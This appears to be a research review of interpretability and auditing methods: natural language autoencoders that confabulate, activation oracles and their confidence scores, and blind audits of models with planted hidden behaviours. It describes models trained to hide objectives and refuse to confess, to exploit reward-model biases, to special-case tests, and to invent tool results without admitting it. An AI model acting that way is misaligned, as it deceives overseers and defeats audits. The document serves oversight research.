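An SAE can reconstruct activations well from latents that match nothing in the network. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is also trained on a reconstruction score, but it rebuilds the activation from a few lines of English. Some errors are easier to find in this format, because many of the claims are about the input text and anyone can check them against it. But researchers usually want claims about what the model intends or suspects, which can't be checked this way. Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, have no reconstruction score, so researchers have tried to attach a confidence to each answer instead.

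### Training a natural language autoencoder

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description z. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description and produces a vector AR(z). Training minimises the average of

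‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations, each scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest error more likely.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense at first, because it has never encountered an activation in place of a token, so the researchers gave the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. Claude never saw the activations, so its lists are guesses based on the text,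 and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "leads the witness". Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

The objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while explained variance rose. A warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style prevent this.

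Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can show what a reader will learn from the descriptions. Suppose an NLA always writes "king" for "queen" and "queen" for "king", and its reconstructor swaps the words back before it rebuilds the activation. More generally, let π be any reversible rewording. If the verbaliser writes π(z) and the reconstructor first undoes π, the output is

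AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z).

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but the claims a person reads change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also argues, without the mathematics, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

### Hidden codes and false claims

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording or order. But a false statement is still false when paraphrased, so passing this check is no evidence that a description is true.

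The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was run on ordinary text, and Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted its claims about the text and checked whether they were true. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat throughout training. In a typical error, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage on Korean history as records of the Joseon dynasty, but it also named a specific chronicle that the passage does not mention. Claims about the theme were true more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were still loosely related to the text.

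In one test for telling true claims from false ones, the researchers deleted a single claim from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that the reconstructor gets some information from false claims.

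The other way was to run the NLA on the last ten tokens of a passage. A claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for repeated themes and treat the result as a hypothesis to confirm with other methods. Repetition is limited evidence, though, because the same verbaliser describes all ten activations and could repeat the same mistake.

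### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï cites an experiment that tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's guesses by corrupting them. The experimenters used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With normal guesses, the NLA reached an explained variance of 0.70.

The experimenters first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." to every guess. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably ended its descriptions with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 iterations, or 12% of the run. They attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions and the fact that a sentence that never varies can't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

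Next, they had Claude add a love of Carthage to the guesses themselves, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The praise also disappeared. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned it, but without praise, as in a reference to Carthage College. The metaphors were related to the text but took up tokens that the verbaliser could use better.

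In the third test, Claude had to identify the important features and then write something related to them but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The experimenters then trained an NLA from these descriptions and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge how many of the NLA's claims were "plausible", meaning true of the text.

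| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the NLA with the false start reconstructed almost as well as the normal NLA, but it still made only about a tenth as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful. Together with the Carthage tests, these results suggest that training removes false content unless it helps reconstruction.

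The experimenters offer two explanations for how false descriptions can allow such good reconstruction. The first is that a few true details provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the final word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each guess, which covers the final token, reached 0.67. The second is that the false claims vary systematically with the text. If passages about Latin America tend to produce claims about Portugal, the reconstructor can learn what "Portugal" stands for, much as in the king and queen example.

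These results come from one small model with a small training set, and may be worse than those for larger models. A language model did the judging. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was reportedly right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Its explained variance was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, so ranking the three by reconstruction would have put the one whose claims were most often right last.

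### Useful descriptions full of unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions separately. To measure usefulness, they gave a judge model only the description and asked it about the source text, such as its topic or tense. The judge also picked the true continuation from ten candidates and predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. To measure truth, they gave the judge both the description and the source text, and had it mark each claim in the description as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

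With descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the judge picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time and answered 79% to 86% of the questions about the text correctly. But 76% to 93% of the claims it assessed were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell, but correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, which is enough to pick out the right continuation from ten.

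Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models and followed them through training with an index of confabulation and writing defects:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)].

R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, D is the number of writing defects per description, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. The index rose along with explained variance, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so these figures should be read with some caution. Most of the rise in the index also came from writing defects, which increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, to about 1.5. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points.

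Even so, a rise of that size differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude models. The two studies used different models, judges and rules for counting claims, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference. Neither study found that claims became more truthful as reconstruction improved.

### Information that reconstruction does not reward

Part of the problem may be that the reward ignores some true information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor must answer with a single vector u of length 1, and its error is

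‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h·u).

The four directions average to zero, so without a description the expected error is 2 whatever the reconstructor answers. Suppose the description correctly reports that the activation is horizontal, which rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor answers "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is still 2, so the description earns no reward even though it is true and informative. In general, the best achievable error depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description.

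The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. Suppose the original activation points right and the noisy copy points about halfway between right and up. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can recover the activation more accurately with the description than without it. The verbaliser's reward is the sum of this improvement over many noise levels. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is about log 2, or one bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely halves.

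| Model and training | Questions answered correctly | Right continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B, standard | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
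| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and was about as useful, although predictions of the model's behaviour got slightly worse on two of them. Most of Flow-NLA's claims were still unsupported. The four-direction example explains why some true claims receive no reward, but not why false claims are rewarded, and the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either. Lek and colleagues add that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

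### Rewarding true claims directly

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-8B normally for 500 iterations, then for another 50 in which a judge added reward for claims that were verifiably true of the text and subtracted it for claims that were verifiably false. Accuracy on such claims rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at naming concepts the experimenters had injected into the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is harder to prove false.

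People decide how far to trust an NLA's claims about a model's thinking partly by how often its claims about the text are right. This remedy can weaken that evidence. If training rewards accuracy only where a judge can check it, the claims about the text can become more accurate while the claims about the model's thinking stay as unreliable as before.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that explained variance is a poor guide to when to stop training. All their evaluations improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating old books and less likely to name a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Recovery of secret words and injected concepts continued to improve for most of the run. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction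 with information that contributes more.

### Claims about the model's thinking

The error rates so far cover only claims about the input text. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation from their scores, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their findings on false claims in the same way. A description such as "the model suspects a test" may be right more or less often than a description of the text. Researchers can test it only indirectly, for instance by checking whether such descriptions become rarer when a scenario is more realistic.

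Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the conversation, truths that the activation itself settles, and truths about the whole process that led to the output. For the first kind, he tested whether a reader could use NLA descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from close rivals. Changing "trademark" to "copyright", for example, turns a true account into a false one. He scored a judge model by its gain over a floor, which is its score when it reads the description of a different conversation:

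gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor).

If the floor is 50% and the judge scores 56%, the gain is 12%. The judge had that gain with NLA descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, and a gain of about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript, the gain was 92% to 100%. Readers of the descriptions did much better when they only had to identify which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions convey the topic but lose most of the details that separate a true account from a similar false one.

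A few claims about processing can be tested by running the model a second time. Denamganaï put a hint in a multiple-choice question, then ran the model again without it. If the answer changed, the hint had caused the original answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. This omission was a silent failure because someone who read the descriptions might have concluded that the hint played no part.

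In a similar test, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 iterations, and none of their changes to the training method clearly helped. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The probe result makes this less likely as a general explanation, though it came from different models and hints.

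In another test, they gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the attempts in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". This is encouraging, but they did not use the test to compare NLAs because results varied too much between training runs.

### Whose knowledge an answer reflects

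A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge. If it reads another model's activation from a text about France and reports that the currency is the euro, the answer could come from the activation or from what the verbaliser already knows about France. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to distinguish these two sources. They studied two forerunners of today's activation oracles: Patchscopes, which pastes an activation into an ordinary model's prompt, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

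One existing benchmark for verbalisers asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, a baseline that gave the verbaliser's underlying model the input text and the question, but no activation, was right 64% of the time. LIT got the same score, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. On Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both methods. A separate model learned to recover the input text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser reports anything about the model beyond its input.

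For a stricter test, they invented biographies of fictional people and trained only the target model on them. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, and LIT identified a person's country 72% of the time. In the second, they shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. In the third, they also invented the countries, foods and games, and both methods scored 0% on every attribute.

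The reverse test is a negative control. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the invented facts, so a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. LIT gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Chance could explain some of these matches, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but they can't have come from information in the target, which was never trained on those facts.

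The scores of zero are harder to interpret. In a related experiment with invented facts, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may have contained little of this information in a readable form. The tests also used 8-billion-parameter models and older methods.

More recent verbalisers do sometimes report information that is missing from the text. In a common test, researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and then ask an activation oracle for the word. The oracle sees only the activations, and without them it could be right for at most one word in 20. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles, which were right 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and the method. Bazzani and Mossing compared NLA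 descriptions with the text itself, and found that Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language from the descriptions, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information was in the text, but Qwen could not report it when asked directly.

### Oracles that stop reporting a word

It seems sensible to train an oracle on activations from the model it will audit. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make it blind to the one thing the auditor is looking for. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), and then trained oracles on the activations of these models. On models that played the game by giving hints, exact recovery of the hidden word was:

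- 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B;
- 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word;
- 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same hidden word.

The blind spot was in the oracle, not in the model being interpreted. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

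The information reached the oracle, since a linear probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's activations near its output, but the word ranked low among the oracle's possible answers. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability, which suggests that these layers divert the information. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact computation. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore the word because it is present in every training activation and so never helps to answer the training questions.

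These oracles often put most of their probability on a single wrong word, so the user can't tell from the answer that it is wrong. The effect was smaller on models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, but every oracle did worse on those models. The experiment covers only one base model and five words, but auditors still have reason to test an oracle on a known secret of the same kind before they trust a negative result from it.

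### How much an oracle's confidence is worth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can use cues in the question to build a plausible answer. A reliable confidence score would help users decide which answers to ignore.

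A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of producing confidence scores on the secret-word task, using 20 words and 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. They grouped the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band. A method that always gave the oracle's overall accuracy as its confidence would have zero calibration error but would be useless for choosing between answers, so they also reported each method's AUC, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones.

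| Source of the confidence | AUC across four oracles | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Scores for the 20 candidate words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

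An oracle's written confidence score predicts whether its answer is correct no better than guessing. One oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample. Another reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named the secret word "blue" and when it gave a wrong answer. The agreement method gave the correct answer 75% confidence and the wrong one 10%. The oracle's probabilities contain useful information about its accuracy that is missing from its written score.

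Scoring a list of candidates worked best and also raised accuracy from between 22% and 43% to between 53% and 65%. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the true word still scored highest among the 20 candidates, so a useless free-text answer doesn't mean the activation lacks the information. But if the true answer isn't on the list, the oracle will still choose a candidate, possibly with high confidence.

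An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no list of candidates and no labelled examples. For this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among sampled answers, mainly to decide which answers to investigate first. An auditor with five labelled secret words can also tune how varied the samples are, which improves calibration. All four oracles came from the same training recipe, and none had been trained on a model that hid the word in question. An oracle with the kind of blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found could give the same wrong word in most of its 20 answers and still get a high agreement score.

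## Testing methods on models with planted behaviours

Running a method on a random network can expose false discoveries but not misses. To measure misses, researchers run blind positive controls, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and count how often an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour can name it using the method. They also need a count without the method as a baseline, because someone who only chats with the model may guess the behaviour. If investigators name 60 of 100 planted behaviours with the method and 55 without it, the method has raised the success rate by 5 percentage points.

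The most exact positive controls involve no training. Researchers compile a short program, such as one that reverses a list, directly into the weights of a small network, so they know what every component does. These networks look little like trained ones, though. For SAEs, artificial activations built from known features do a similar job. Work on language models mostly uses model organisms, which researchers make by giving an existing model some further training, called fine-tuning. There are three main ways to plant a behaviour:

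- **Transcripts.** The model imitates conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model learns from thousands of invented reports and articles that describe the behaviour.
- **Preference pairs.** Each prompt comes with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

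### The auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which they trained a secret objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). But a team can't repeat the game once it knows the objective, and four teams are too few to compare tools.

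In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. The rebuilt model recommended films, urged users to vote and wrote numbers with needless decimal places, because its training documents said that reward models favour such answers. After further training to resist questioning, it almost never confessed. The researchers then looked at the 20 SAE latents that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One was also active wherever the model exploited a bias. In the original Llama, the same latent was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text.

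The researchers could see why this latent mattered because they already knew the objective. They are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't, and such a team might well have dismissed it as a latent for technical writing. A positive control is therefore a fair test of a method only if the person reading the method's output doesn't know the answer.

### What internal access adds to questioning

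An audit may succeed without any help from the interpretability tool. If a model will state its hidden rule when asked, an investigator with an SAE may succeed by asking the right question, not by using the SAE. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they built 720 models to remove it.

Each model is a copy of Gemma 2 2B trained to make a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields. In one scenario, the decision is whether to violate a safety policy, given fields such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. The other two scenarios are about buying a car and choosing a film. Each model's decision rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, a model might output yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that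 followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples.

They also trained the models to give three kinds of self-reports. A third of the models answer only yes or no. Another third add a faithful reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest give a confident but misleading reason, taken from a different rule that shares no fields with the real one.

In each test, an agent receives ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on them. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 uses it to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs. The tools include two attribution methods, the gradient and relevance patching (RelP). RelP is related to the gradient but uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The tools also include the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and lists the words it would produce, and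 circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influenced each other as the model produced its answer.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
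| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Reading the model's explanation worked better than any internal tool when the explanation was faithful. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two attribution methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Agents that read misleading explanations did worse than agents with no extra information, and named the decoy fields more often than expected by chance.

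Accuracy understates RelP's contribution because predicting answers also requires working out thresholds, such as whether the cutoff for risk is 70 or 50, and ten examples are rarely enough for that. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored whether the agent named the right fields. Without explanations, the F1 score on this measure was 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% with the examples alone. For rules that used four fields, RelP's lead in naming fields grew to 22.7 points, although every agent that used a language model predicted only 57% to 61% of answers correctly.

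### A limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictors,

(accuracy with W) − (accuracy without W) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers carries about 0.69 nats. If a tool supplies 0.005 nats, the limit is √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 points. If it supplies 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 points.

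To see why the limit holds, suppose the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of p without the tool and p′ with it. The tool can't raise the predictor's expected accuracy by more than the average distance between p and p′, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the information, I. If a faithful explanation already reveals the rule, almost no uncertainty about the answer remains, so I is close to zero and no tool can add much. A gain of 5 points for the best predictor requires at least 0.005 nats, but a tool can supply far more than that without improving anyone's accuracy.

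The agents in the experiment did not predict as well as possible, so a measured gain may partly reflect better use of the ten examples. A simple program with no access to the model's internals took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the examples. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones. The gradient scored 77.9% and 77.6% in the same two cases, while RelP beat the program by 2.6 points and only 0.2 points. The program had an unfair advantage because it knew that the rule was a decision tree, but its results suggest that a cleverer investigator could get much of the benefit of attribution from the examples alone.

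### Why most of the tools failed

For 80 of the car models, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's importance scores was explained by which of five fields was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether that field was in the rule. Being in the rule explained another 55.5% of the variation for RelP and another 19.0% for the gradient. For the logit lens, it explained only another 2.3%, while the identity of the field explained 46.8%.

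The logit lens therefore mostly showed that the input mentioned a brand, for example, whether or not the brand affected the decision. This is a silent failure because the output is readable and true of the input but irrelevant to the decision. Scores from SAE latents separated fields in the rule from other fields no better than guessing (AUC about 0.50), whereas both attribution methods scored above 0.79.

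Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It tested 78 variants, including ones based on SAE latents, attention weights and hidden states. The best was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP, a difference mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no new source of information in the network.

### Evidence that investigators don't use

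*AuditBench* is closer to a real audit because the investigator has to name a behaviour in an open-ended search. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made two versions of each behaviour, one planted with transcripts and the other with synthetic documents. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess, which makes 56 models. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates answers that don't confess. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalises answers that do.

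The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that can chat with the model and use one other tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no internal access. It has a second model write up to 100 varied openings, lets the audited model continue them as plain text and shows the agent the results. The five internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had made the model:

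| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess with | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They describe three causes, one of which is that agents neglect tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple version of text completion, agents never called it. Another cause is that misleading output draws agents away from strategies that would have worked. For example, one steering tool pushes the model towards honesty, but models steered this way often admit to faults they don't have. Agents investigated these false confessions, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

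The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handles only the test cases. The SAE found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue to anyone who knows the answer, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The SAE helped on another model, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation. Its latents for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and the agent named the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the SAE. With activation oracles, the agent named it in 14 of 16.

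Developers often judge a tool by asking someone who knows the planted behaviour whether the tool's output points to it. Sheshadri and colleagues used a check of this kind to refine their tools, but this measures only whether the output contains the evidence. The agent's success rate is closer to what an auditor needs. However, an agent allowed ten guesses isn't penalised for nine wrong ones, so the rate doesn't show how often a tool leads to a convincing false accusation.

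Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides a behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds half of all such behaviours, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If it finds 22%, the chance is still about 8%. A clean audit is therefore more reassuring if real models resemble the easiest group than if they resemble the hardest.

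### Traces left by narrow training

One reason to doubt the resemblance is that fine-tuning on a single topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model organism and the model it was made from. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

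They turned this average difference into words with Patchscope. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". They also added the difference to a model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked a model trained to love cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its joke included "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms: 20 trained on false facts, six trained on harmful advice, six that hide a secret word, and the cat lover. One agent saw the words and the steered answers, and could send the models five prompts. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms and the details for 30%. Even with 50 prompts, an agent without this information identified the subject for 39% and the details for 1%.

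They suspect that the models have overfitted. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by shifting all its activations towards cakes, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, so the shift had been making those predictions worse. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was small and no larger than that of a comparison direction.

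A method can therefore do well on such an organism without detecting the behaviour at all, just by picking up traces of cakes while the model processes an unrelated web page. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces, and a behaviour that emerges during broad training might also leave few or none. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When half of the data was unrelated, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

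### The same behaviour planted in different ways

A behaviour that appears more often is presumably easier to detect, so a fair comparison of training methods needs models that show the behaviour about equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of the model showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version's.

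Their 61 models, based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, cover seven training methods. Six use transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh is meant to be more realistic, and relies on OLMo's developers having published all its training data. The experimenters altered part of the original preference data to include the quirk, then reran that stage of training. They also made 96 distilled models by training a fresh model of the other type on transcripts written by one of the organisms or by a model instructed to show the quirk.

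They tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement of it called the Jacobian lens. Detectability varied widely between versions of the same quirk, and the ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk and from one base model to the other. These are the average rates at which an investigator could name the quirk from an activation oracle's answers:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk named correctly |
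|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered version of the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Across all student models distilled from trained models, the rate was 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a mark because the training text is stylistically odd. A distilled model learns the quirk from another model's ordinary answers, so it may not pick up that mark.

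Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons with OLMo, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because the two studies differed in strength matching. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, more mixing also produced weaker false beliefs. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than equally submarine-prone models trained on data from existing collections. Shuffling the order of the data changed little, but the experimenters tried this only with the baking quirk, which was hard to detect with or without shuffling.

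The oracles received activations from prompts that do not trigger the quirk. If a model mentions submarines only when the military comes up, its activations on a prompt about something else may contain no trace of submarines, and an oracle that reports none would be right. In that case, a low score means the model lacks the kind of trace Minder and colleagues found, not necessarily that the oracle misread the activations. The same oracle might do better on activations from a military prompt, but an auditor who doesn't know the quirk wouldn't know to use one.

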